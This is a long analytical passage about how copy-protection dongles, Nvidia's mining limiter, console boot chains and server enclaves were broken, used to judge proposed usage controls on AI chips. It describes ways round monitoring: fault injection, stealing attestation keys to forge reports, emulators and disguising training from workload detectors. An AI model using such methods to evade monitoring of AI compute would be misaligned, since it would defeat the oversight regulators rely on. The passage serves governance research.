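The 2007 contest tested CodeMeter, which keeps its keys in a smartcard chip and can also run selected functions there. MacTech's *Wibu-Systems competes against hackers in an international contest* (2007) gives the terms, including a prize of €32,768. Entrants paid €32 for a dongle and had six weeks, from 1 February to 14 March, to make a program run without it and to find a hidden text. Each entrant had a valid licence for the main program but not for a second function inside it.

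None of the 1,092 entrants from 27 countries cracked the protection, according to the company's announcement in MacTech's *International proof of security* (2007). A few sent partial solutions and received €1,000 each. The dongle disabled its licence when it detected an attack. This happened to many entrants, and some asked for a second activation.

The Blurry Box contest began on 15 May 2017 and gave entrants three weeks to make a computer game run without its dongle, for a prize of €50,000, according to the Horst Görtz Institute for IT security in Bochum (*50.000 Euro for hacking the Blurry Box from WIBU-Systems*). Wibu-Systems counted 315 participants. Two submitted solutions, and a jury of outside academics rejected both but awarded the two entrants €1,000 each, according to Silicon Trust's *Hackers fail to crack Wibu-Systems new encryption scheme Blurry Box* (2017). Broadnax and colleagues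 add that neither submission contained working program code.

A vendor's contest is weak evidence that its dongle is secure, partly because the expected winnings are small. Even if one entrant had been certain to win, the average entrant could have expected only about €30 in 2007, less than the price of the dongle, and about €159 in 2017 for up to three weeks' work. Someone who could break a dongle used across German industry might earn more by selling the method or using it quietly. Contests also last only weeks or months, while a product stays on sale for years.

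The vendor also chooses the program and the rules, and has an interest in the result. At least one designer of Blurry Box, Jörn Müller-Quade, worked at an institution that helped organise the contest. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music-industry forum, offered $10,000 for breaking each of six protection technologies. The magazine Salon quoted insiders as saying that hackers had beaten all six, but the forum replied that it did not yet know, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (2000).

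Still, several hundred people had a working dongle in each of the last two contests, and none broke its protection in the time allowed. They would probably have found an easy flaw like the one that let the Kaunas team bypass a simple dongle in ten minutes.

### Cubase, iLok and the missing record

Music software should provide a longer test, because many people wanted it and dongles protected it for decades. In *Avoid Dongle Disasters*, a guide for readers of Sound on Sound, Walker (2008) ranked Pace Anti-Piracy's iLok as probably the most widely used dongle in audio. Syncrosoft's key, later called eLicenser, came second and protected Steinberg's Cubase. Walker describes both as stores for licences, so their record is better evidence about dongles in general than about running code in them.

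There are no reliable dates for the emulation of either key. In *Cubase on Steam instead of dongle*, a thread on Steinberg's forum, a user claimed in 2016 that no full version of Cubase had been cracked since 2009. If so, the protection had failed by 2009, but later versions held for at least seven years, more than twice the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip. But a contributor to another thread, *Version of Cubase that does not use the dongle*, insisted that outsiders had never broken Steinberg's protection and had readily broken iLok's. The two claims about Cubase contradict each other, and neither contributor offered proof.

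There also seems to be no reliable public account of an emulator for CodeMeter's current dongles. That is consistent with a strong design, but the people most likely to know of a break have little reason to publish it. Anyone who recovered a program's hidden functions could give every user of that version a copy that needs no dongle. The publisher could then hide different functions in the next release.

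### Why vendors gave up dongles that still worked

Steinberg began replacing eLicenser with online activation in the last quarter of 2021. KVR Audio, a music-software site, gave convenience as the reason and did not mention any break of its protection. Apple had already dropped the dongle from its Logic Pro 8 audio program, and IK Multimedia had stopped using HASP dongles for its mastering software in 2001, according to Walker.

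Dongles were a nuisance. In 2008 a blank iLok cost about £30 and a Syncrosoft key about £17, and musicians often had to buy one separately to use software they had already paid for. People snapped dongles against walls or trod on them, and thieves mistook them for memory sticks. Pace usually replaced a faulty iLok, but its owner could not use the software in the meantime unless the publisher took part in a scheme that cost $30 a year. One reader had two iLoks fail within six weeks and could not use some plug-ins for about five days each time.

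Losing a dongle was worse, because Steinberg and Waves, another audio publisher, required customers who lost one to buy the software again. In a forum thread titled *Please get rid of this dongle*, a Cubase user who had lost a key while moving house put the loss at $899 and refused to buy the product again. Another user needed an adapter to use the dongle while travelling because their laptop had only the newer USB-C sockets.

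By then the dongle was also becoming redundant. Pace and Syncrosoft kept online records of the licences on each key, and a publisher with such a record can check the customer's account directly. Wibu-Systems now also lets publishers run hidden code on its servers instead of in a dongle. Dongles remain useful where there is no internet connection, and Thales' *Software Copy Protection* lists this among their advantages, along with low cost and portability between computers.

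Software that depends on a dongle still needs it after the dongle is retired. In *License for SX3*, a musician who wanted to open old projects learned that Cubase SX3 still would not start without a licence of the older eLicenser type. Another contributor explained that removing the protection would mean paying a developer to do it and a tester to check the result.

### Licence software as a way in for attackers

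A dongle needs software on the customer's computer to talk to it, and that software can have flaws. In July 2017 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported several in a service that Gemalto supplied with its dongles. Gemalto then owned the HASP and Sentinel products. Some of the flaws allowed an attacker elsewhere on the network to run programs on the customer's computer. According to Kaspersky Lab ICS CERT's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in popular license manager* (2017), plugging in the dongle could install the vulnerable software automatically.

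Kaspersky Lab (2018) estimated in January that hundreds of thousands of systems or more might be affected, many of them in companies and industrial plants. Information Security Buzz's *Vulnerabilities Found In USB Tokens Used In Industrial Control Systems* (2018) reported 14 flaws. Computer Weekly reported that the software also added an exception to the Windows firewall without properly telling the user, so the computer remained open to attack over the network. An official advisory, AusCERT's *ESB-2018.0340* (2018), confirmed that attackers did not need to log in and directed customers to an update.

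Like Gemalto's licence software, Wibu-Systems' CodeMeter had a flaw. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, notified Wibu-Systems of it in October 2011, and the company fixed it in version 4.40. Critics of usage controls on AI chips similarly object that a control added for the regulator's benefit could give attackers a new way in. Customers who used dongles bore the risk of protection that the publisher had chosen. A factory that depended on the protected program could not remove the licence software without losing the program too.

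## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, began selling graphics cards designed to run one kind of calculation used in cryptocurrency mining at half speed. Few products have come closer to a usage control on an AI accelerator, because the cards limited what people could do with a processor they had already bought.

Nvidia's limit applied to Ethereum mining. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, then rewarded people whose computers validated its transactions by computing huge numbers of hashes, a repetitive calculation that graphics cards did well. As Ethereum's price rose, miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any.

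In February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at half speed. The card's driver, the software through which a computer operates it, would detect specific features of the Ethereum algorithm and slow the card down. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for professional miners. These had no display outputs, so they were useless for games.

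### Driver, firmware and chip

Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, it consisted almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, unlike games and most other calculations. He had not seen the limiter slow any other use of the RTX 3060. The driver also checked the width of the card's connection to the computer, which is often narrow in machines that run many cards for mining.

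The driver runs on the owner's computer, so the owner could have replaced it with one that did not limit mining. Nvidia therefore made the driver, the chip and the card's firmware check one another in what it called a secure handshake. The card accepted only drivers and firmware that Nvidia had signed. Every RTX 3060 driver published up to then contained the limiter, so owners could not go back to an older version without it.

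According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, Nvidia first told the magazine that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", then replaced this with a statement that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver". The second claim is much narrower, because it does not cover a mistake by Nvidia or a miner who leaves the driver alone and finds a way to mine without triggering the limiter.

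### Nvidia's own driver lifts the limit

The limiter first failed less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. Nvidia had given developers and testers of Windows a preliminary driver, version 470.05, and two German technology sites found that it let the card mine at full speed. Notebookcheck put the speed at 45 to 50 million hashes per second (MH/s), compared with 25 under the limit. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

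By then it was too late, because the card accepted the driver as signed by Nvidia, the driver had no expiry date, and anyone could pass on a copy. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, estimated that an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day in profit. At that rate, a card bought at the list price of $329 would have paid for itself in about 66 days. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because the check on the card's connection still worked.

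This had the same effect as the earlier attacks that remove the check, but no attacker was involved. A valid signature does not prove that the maker meant to release the software or still wants devices to run it, so one careless release can undo a control that depends on signatures.

Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that Nvidia had restored the limit on the RTX 3060 with a new driver, version 466.27. In May Nvidia began shipping cards with revised firmware that blocked drivers older than a set version, including those that lacked the limiter. It put the revised limiter into new RTX 3060 cards from mid-May, and from the end of May into new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR).

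But the new firmware could not limit cards that people already owned. Nvidia confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the lower speed applied only to newly made cards with the label. The RTX 3080 had been on sale without a limit for eight months. Smith expected that owners of the original RTX 3060 could keep using the faulty driver indefinitely.

### From half speed back to full speed

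On 15 August 2021, less than three months after the LHR cards appeared, the mining program NBMiner began to bypass the revised limiter. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that it raised mining speed from 50% to between 68% and 70% of that of an unrestricted card. Miners therefore recovered about two fifths of the speed they had lost. Liu calculated in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* that an RTX 3060 Ti would now reach up to 41 MH/s, compared with about 60 MH/s without a limit.

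NBMiner worked on both Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers, so it did not depend on another faulty driver release. It probably exploited a weakness in how the driver recognised or slowed down mining. Some miners got round the limit another way, by mining Ethereum and a second cryptocurrency at the same time, which together used the card's full capacity.

The next threat to the limiter came from a breach of Nvidia's network. The company discovered it on 23 February 2022 and said the intruder had taken employee passwords and proprietary information and begun to publish them, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022). A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data. In a message quoted by the security company Sophos, the group threatened to publish a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia updated the firmware of every 30-series card to remove the limiter.

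SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, published on 3 March, reported that the thieves had already released the source code of Nvidia's drivers, including those for its data-centre and AI chips. The thieves were also selling what they said was a driver without the limiter, first for $10 and then for $1 million. They had a financial motive for making these claims, and a driver rebuilt from stolen code would still have had to pass the card's signature check.

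Even so, publishing the source code could have hurt the limiter more than it would hurt a well-designed cipher. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, but a miner who knows exactly what the driver looks for has a better chance of avoiding detection.

The full bypass came ten weeks after Nvidia discovered the theft. On Saturday 7 May 2022 (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022), the mining company NiceHash announced that its software restored 100% of mining speed on every limited card except two recent models. The Polish site Benchmark.pl verified this, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Mann (2022), in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, noted that NiceHash did not explain its method, presumably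 to prevent Nvidia from fixing the weakness. Without that explanation, we cannot tell whether the stolen material helped. NiceHash had been working on the problem since at least August 2021, when it announced its own partial bypass.

The two exceptions, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte version of the RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter. Weeks later, NiceHash restored about 90% of their mining speed, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reported.

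| Date | Event | Mining speed compared with an unrestricted card | Time since the limiter's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | about 50% | none |
| Mid-March 2021 | Nvidia's faulty driver lifts the limit on the RTX 3060 | 90% to 100%, on some Windows computers | under 3 weeks |
| Late May 2021 | Three more models get the revised limiter | about 50% | 3 months |
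| 15 August 2021 | Partial bypass by NBMiner | 68% to 70% | under 6 months |
| 7 May 2022 | Full bypass by NiceHash, for all but two limited models | 100% | just over 14 months |
| Some weeks later | NiceHash's bypass for the other two models | about 90% | about 15 months |
| October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limiter from its driver | 100% | between 19 and 20 months |

Each of the mining programs was a class break, since anyone who downloaded one could use it on every card it supported. Miners also did not need to install later drivers, so a repair by Nvidia would not have reached anyone who stayed on an old version. The security module that CNAS proposed for AI chips is meant to prevent this by forcing owners to update.

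On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a way of validating transactions that needs no mining. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), reports emerged on 13 October that Nvidia had quietly removed the limiter from its latest driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum that people could still mine. The new driver raised the card's mining speed from 75 to 103 MH/s, still far too slow to make a profit.

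The revised limiter worked fully for less than three months and partly for almost nine more. On most cards, it did nothing for the last four months before mining ended. The signature checks have a better record, since there seems to be no public account of a miner forging Nvidia's signature or altering a chip, though NiceHash's undisclosed method may have defeated some part of the handshake.

### A product for one group of customers

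Nvidia built the limiter to separate gamers from miners and did not design it to withstand attack by a state. The company said it wanted its gaming cards to reach gamers. Smith also pointed to commercial motives. Nvidia's mining cards sold for higher prices. Miners had flooded the market with used gaming cards when mining collapsed in 2018, and those who bought mining cards instead would not do so in the next collapse.

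It is hard to tell how well this worked. TechSpot reported that 80% of the current-generation cards Nvidia shipped in one quarter of 2021 had the limiter, and took this as a sign that most had gone to gamers. But miners could still use limited cards, and by the time of that report they had NBMiner. Nvidia admitted in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its chips. Few miners seem to have switched to the special cards, which brought in $266 million in the quarter TechSpot covered, less than the $400 million Nvidia had expected. Graphics card prices fell steadily in early 2022, but cryptocurrency prices were falling too, so the limiter may have had little to do with it.

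Halving the mining speed was a sensible deterrent because miners would stop buying a card that was no longer profitable. A state that wants computing power can accept getting less of it for its money. A miner would have needed 200 limited cards, or about 145 after NBMiner's bypass, to match 100 unrestricted ones, and a government might buy that many. The limit would hinder it more if export controls also restricted how many chips it could get.

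The limiter also faced only attackers who wrote software or stole files, and nobody needed to open up a card to beat it. CNAS warns that companies do not usually design commercial protections against well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia has since opposed hard-wired kill switches, calling them "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The company makes an exception for optional software that the user controls, but buyers of LHR cards could not turn the limiter off.

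### Recognising AI training

A similar limiter for AI chips would have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference) and from ordinary scientific computing. Researchers can already do this well when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, using only readings the chips already report. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, worked from outside the chip, measuring the power drawn by an Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other programs, the method separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The step that updates the model made training especially easy to recognise.

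Error rates of 2% or 3% would be a serious problem for a limiter that slowed the chip immediately, though they would be tolerable in a monitor that alerts an inspector, who can look at many recordings before acting. If errors fell at random, a system that judged each five-second stretch of work with 97% accuracy would make a mistake about once every three minutes.

Deliberate evasion is a harder problem. Miners had to produce exactly the hashes the Ethereum network would accept, and they still got round the limiter. AI developers have more freedom, because they can change the order or pace of training, or mix it with other work, and still get a useful model. Gargiulo tried four ways of disguising training as inference, but did not intend them as a comprehensive test.

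*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), which identified mining from a processor's internal event counters, acknowledged that miners could add extra operations to hide it, but argued that this would slow mining and reduce profit. The limiter's early history fits that argument, since miners were still losing about 30% of their speed in August 2021. By May 2022 most had stopped losing any speed, but this may not contradict the argument, because NiceHash may have used a method other than disguise.

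The limiter also relied on software on the owner's computer to recognise mining. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits inside the chip, with no interface that software could reach, that would slow AI work by restricting its access to memory. In simulations of an older Nvidia data-centre chip, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. Shrinking the chip's shared cache greatly slowed prompt processing but barely affected answer generation, while adding delay to the cache greatly slowed answer generation but barely affected prompt processing.

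Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. They do not settle how to decide when the chip should slow down, but suggest either a detector on the chip, which would need advances in understanding what AI models are doing internally, or a signed command from a trusted authority.

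## Security processors in game consoles and servers

Game console makers have been building locks into their chips for about 25 years. Like dongle makers, they are defending against their own customers, who own the device, keep it at home and may want to run software that the maker has not approved. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Tony Chen of Microsoft explained in a talk that year that makers sell consoles below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy can threaten the whole business.

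The first console locks were separate chips. Nintendo's home console of the 1980s had one that stopped it from running unlicensed cartridges. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes how people got past it. Atari's subsidiary Tengen studied the chip and manufactured a clone that emulated it. Console owners disabled the chip, and some cartridge makers made it fail with a burst of voltage, which was an early, crude form of fault injection.

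A separate security chip is vulnerable because its signals travel along the circuit board, where people can read, block or replace them. The podcast Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons makes this point when discussing Pluton, Microsoft's project to move security circuits into a PC's main processor, where the wires are microscopic and sealed in plastic. Modern consoles and servers likewise have a security processor, a small computer on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, with its own memory and keys.

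The security processor runs first when the device starts. The factory fixes its first instructions, known as start-up code or boot ROM, permanently in the silicon. This code checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. Nothing checks the start-up code itself, so it has to be unchangeable to prevent an attacker from replacing it, which means the maker cannot change it either.

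### One mistake in every Nintendo Switch

Nintendo released the Switch, a portable console with an Nvidia Tegra X1 chip, in March 2017. About 13 months later, the researcher Kate Temkin and the hacking group fail0verflow published attacks on the console in the same week. Temkin blamed a "coding mistake" in the chip's read-only start-up code, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). The mistake let anyone with physical access to the console bypass the signature check and run their own firmware.

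Every console sold until then had the same chip with the same code, so the attack worked on all of them. Later security checks could not make up for the mistake, because an attacker could replace the programs that performed them. Software updates could not fix it either, because the flawed code was read-only. The Nvidia Shield TV, an Nvidia tablet and Google's Pixel C used the same chip and probably had the same flaw, according to Android Authority's *Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor flaw opens the homebrew floodgates* (2018).

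Secrecy would not have protected the Switch for long. GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare* reported that the hackers had told Google, Nintendo and Nvidia about the flaw three months before publishing. Temkin had planned to wait until June to release full details, unless someone else published first. A third group, Team Xecuter, was already working on its own Switch firmware using the same flaw or a very similar one.

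Nintendo later sold consoles with the flaw fixed, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*. As with Nvidia's mining limiter, the fix applied only to newly made units. If an AI chip had a similar flaw, its maker could fix it in the next batch, but chips already sold would remain vulnerable for as long as they were in use.

A class break may attract few users. *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by members of fail0verflow (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), reported 73 million Nintendo Wii consoles, 30 million of them with vulnerable start-up software, but only 1 million users of the Homebrew Channel, a popular program for running unauthorised software. A console maker can tolerate that loss. AI chips have far fewer owners, and a single owner may have thousands of chips, so one determined customer could unlock a large amount of computing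 power.

### Why the Xbox One lasted twelve years

Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013. In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed the first public, reproducible break of its hardware protection, as TechSpot reported. By then Microsoft had been selling the console's successor for more than five years.

According to Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Microsoft's designers assumed that the console's owner could tamper with its storage and even its main memory. They therefore trusted only the processor itself, whose features were so small that altering them would not be worth the cost. 3mdeb reports that Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600.

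The Xbox One's designers also prepared for some of its software to be compromised. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of Gaasedelen's talk, describes separate layers of software, each with its own signature and protection. The keys changed with new versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games. Each key was available only during the stage of start-up that needed it, and the security processor blocked a return to older software. Nvidia's mining limiter had no comparable protection at first, so one faulty driver could still lift the limit after Nvidia withdrew that driver.

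That left the start-up code as the only critical piece Microsoft could not replace. The company kept this code very small and added circuits to detect disturbances, random delays to make disturbances harder to time, and repeated checks in case one check went wrong. Schneier (2026) notes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that the chip also revealed almost nothing about its operation, so Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to study it.

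Gaasedelen eventually used fault injection against the start-up code. The designers had anticipated this kind of attack, but their countermeasures did not stop it. The weakness is in the silicon, like the flaw in the Switch, so Microsoft cannot patch it.

Software could exploit the Switch's programming error in the same way on every console, but fault injection requires work on the hardware of each Xbox One. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as too complex for widespread use, and it works only on the original model. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of slides from a Microsoft talk, reports that Microsoft had strengthened a later version, the Xbox One X, against fault injection. What Gaasedelen learned may still help others who study the design.

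The $600 target would be much too low for AI chips. A data-centre GPU can cost around $30,000, so an attack costing $600 per chip would add about 2% to the price. A designer who wanted the attack to cost as much as the chip would need a target about 50 times higher. A state that could not legally buy the chips might pay even more than that for an attack.

### Heated seats and other paid features

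Fault injection has also defeated locks on features that customers had physically received but not paid for. Tesla has sold cars with equipment such as rear heated seats already installed, and switched it on by software after a further payment. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and the independent researcher Oleg Drokin demonstrated such an attack on the AMD-based entertainment computer in recent Tesla models, which let them run their own software and unlock paid features.

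The attack on Tesla reused a weakness in AMD's security processor that a team led by Robert Buhren had already demonstrated, as covered in Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers*. That work was on servers, where the processor was supposed to protect cloud customers. A weakness found in one product can therefore turn up in an unrelated one when both makers buy the same component. Tesla could not fix the fault with a software update.

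The researchers also extracted a key, unique to the car, that identified it to Tesla's internal network. Because each car has its own key, someone who wanted to impersonate a second car would need to attack that one too. Unlocking a paid feature such as heated seats requires no such key, because an owner who controls the computer that enforces the restriction can remove it.

A usage control on an AI chip would be equally weak if it were a firmware setting. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in their study of add-on controls for AI chips, warn that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attacks. A well-timed fault can make the signature check accept firmware that the maker never signed, unless the chip is protected against such faults. Firmware controls could be introduced quickly on existing chips, but they would have only the physical protection those chips already have.

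### Design or motive

In 2007 a speaker at a hackers' congress in Germany argued that people would eventually break any popular device that ran only approved software. The speaker presented a table of how long each device had lasted, and updated it in a 2010 blog post, *Playstation 3 Hacking*. Of the 12 devices with a known time to break, hackers broke 7 within four months and all but Sony's PlayStation 3 within about a year. The devices included phones and music players as well as consoles.

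| Console | Launch | Time to first public break | Explanations other than design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Hackers were busy with the Xbox |
| Microsoft Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | |
| Microsoft Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | |
| Sony PlayStation 3 | 2006 | nearly 4 years | Owners could install Linux until 2009 or 2010 |
| Nintendo Wii | 2006 | 1 month | |
| Microsoft Xbox One | 2013 | about 12 years | Owners could run their own programs in a developer mode |
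| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | about 13 months | |

Consoles with better security generally took longer to break, but the blog post notes two exceptions. The GameCube's protection was weak but lasted a year because hackers were more interested in the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3 had strong protection, but Sony also let owners install Linux, so hobbyists who wanted a general-purpose computer already had one. In September 2009 Sony began selling a slimmer model without this option, and the following April it removed the option from older consoles that installed its update. In August 2010 an Australian company announced a device that broke the console's protection. bushing and colleagues therefore measured the PlayStation 3's resistance as 12 months from when Sony first dropped the Linux option, the same as for the Xbox 360.

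This is the closest thing to an experiment in the console record, because the hardware stayed broadly the same while the owners' reasons for attacking it changed. But it is only one case, and readers of the post disputed it. Several argued that a commercial product like this took many months to develop, so work on it might have started before Sony removed the option. The device appealed mainly because it could run copied games, which Linux had never offered. Some readers also thought that hackers talked about hobbyist software mainly to make piracy look respectable. Felix Domke, who had broken the Xbox 360, replied that most of the technically original attacks had come from people with no commercial interest, and that others then exploited them for profit.

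The times in the table also depend on what counts as a break. It gives the Xbox 360 twelve months, but people had altered the console's disc drive to play copied games before then. One reader objected that the table equated a patchable flaw with the collapse of the original Xbox's whole chain of checks. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, makes the related criticism that researchers often cite console modification chips to show that devices need physical protection from tampering, without discussing the design errors that made those chips work.

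The table's figures for the original Xbox, Wii, Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 are the most useful for AI chips. According to bushing and colleagues, all four had start-up code on the chip and used public-key cryptography, the technique behind digital signatures. Their security lasted between one month and nearly four years, so those features did not guarantee long-lasting protection.

Motive may also help explain the Xbox One's record. Since 2016 Microsoft has let owners switch an ordinary Xbox One into a developer mode that runs their own programs, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack it. Still, Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that people eventually broke into other consoles of the same period, and Gaasedelen's difficulties suggest that the design mattered a great deal. The record supports the claim that time to break depends on motive as well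 as design, but it isn't enough to determine how much each contributes.

Few hobbyists own a data-centre GPU, so fewer people will look for flaws in AI chips than in consoles, but those who find them may keep them secret. Sony and Microsoft could reduce the motive to attack their consoles by letting owners do something harmless that many of them wanted. Designers of a control that exists to deny someone computing power can't make a similar concession, because the computing power is what the attacker wants.

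### Reports from servers that run AI

Servers have a different use for on-chip security. A company that rents a cloud server may want to hide its data from the provider, and an AI developer may want to run a valuable model on someone else's machines without exposing it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia offer protected areas, called trusted execution environments or secure enclaves, that are supposed to keep data private even from someone who controls the server's operating system. Attestation lets a remote customer check that the protection is on.

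Secure enclaves, like dongles, have been used to prevent copying. Intel first put its SGX enclaves in personal computers, partly to stop users from extracting copyrighted material such as high-definition films (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Ars Technica). Chipmakers later extended the idea to servers, where enclaves now protect some of the machines that run AI.

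Nvidia's H100 was the first AI accelerator with comprehensive features of this kind, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. Each H100 has its own private key, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, so a customer can verify that a signed report came from a genuine chip. The customer also has to trust the main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, which runs the protected virtual machine that sends work to the GPU.

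In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had obtained signing keys from current Intel server processors through physical access to the servers' memory. The equipment for the attack, which they called TEE.fail, cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. A month earlier, a team at KU Leuven in Belgium had published an attack on the encrypted memory of older servers that used a device costing about $50. KU Leuven (2025) warned that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could carry out such an attack without leaving a trace.

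The failed assumption was that encrypting data in memory would be enough to protect it. The memory is outside the processor, in the part of the machine that Microsoft's designers had chosen not to trust. Early SGX chips protected at most 256 megabytes, so they could use strong encryption. Servers may have to protect terabytes, so their makers chose a weaker form that slows them down less.

False reports could then pass as genuine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, the TEE.fail team produced an Intel attestation with nonsensical contents that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The team also showed that AI work could run unprotected while the customer received reports that Nvidia's protection was on.

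The team did this without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. The GPU's report did not identify the virtual machine it was serving, so the team could present a real report from one GPU as evidence for work done elsewhere. Goodin names the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as affected. Their keys may be harder to steal, because their memory sits inside the same package as the processor. But a secure GPU key does not help a customer who relies on the combined report if the GPU's report can come from another machine.

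The attack came about two years and three months after Nvidia released the software that enabled the H100's protection, which is less than the assumed three-year working life of an AI chip.

### How a stolen key brings emulation back

A nonce stops anyone from replaying an old attestation report, but it does not help once someone has a copy of the chip's private key. Their computer can put the nonce into any report they like and sign it, and the checker cannot tell from the report alone that the genuine chip did not produce it.

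The result is an emulator, as it was when someone extracted the secret from a dongle. The software that signs the reports can run on hardware quite different from the original processor. Goodin points out that even another manufacturer's processor could then be passed off as having Intel's protection.

Suppose a regulator requires 1,000 chips to report every day that they are running approved software. The owner extracts the key from one of them and installs it in an emulator, which sends a report that passes verification each day while the real chip runs other software.

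Unlike many dongle emulators, this one would impersonate only a single chip if every chip had its own key, so the owner would need 1,000 keys to free all 1,000 chips. If the owner used one key for several machines, the regulator might notice the same identity appearing too often, provided the reports identified individual chips and somebody compared them. The regulator could also stop accepting a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on computer security, notes that processors with known vulnerabilities have kept their trusted status for months.

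Stealing 1,000 keys may still be affordable. The equipment costs less than $1,000 and can be reused on the next server, so the attacks mainly require time and skill. Ansari's argument that nobody could economically attack thousands of chips assumed slow work on the silicon itself. It is much less persuasive for a chip whose secrets can leak through parts outside it.

The TEE.fail team suggested that attestation should also verify the server's location, so that customers would know whether it was in a well-guarded data centre. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that customers cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable building or "an attacker's basement". But a stolen signing key could defeat a location check too.

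### Physical attacks and the vendors' promises

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said that the 2025 research did not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type were out of scope, meaning that its enclaves were not designed to resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the same and added that the company planned no mitigations. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduced the risk to its GPUs. Goodin reports that Nvidia also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

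Cost is part of the reason that server memory is not fully protected from physical attack. An Intel spokesman said that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in the total cost of owning a server. The memory encryption is built into the hardware, so no software or firmware update can repair it.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since guards, cameras and strict rules keep most people away from the machines. The banks' security modules of the 1990s were likewise safe mainly because of the rooms they stood in. But chipmakers also recommend enclaves for servers in remote places, where an intruder may well reach the hardware. Moore, head of the security company RunZero, told Goodin that protection against people with physical access was "the entire point". Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*,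 agreed that this was exactly the threat enclaves were supposed to address.

Excluding physical attacks leaves out the most important case for a control on AI chips, because the chip's owner controls physical access to it. Some enclave users have responded by restricting whose hardware they accept. Secret Network, a blockchain service that had accepted servers from anyone, introduced a list of known operators and stopped admitting new operators. A regulator could similarly restrict chips to trusted data centres, but smuggled chips would go to buyers outside that group.

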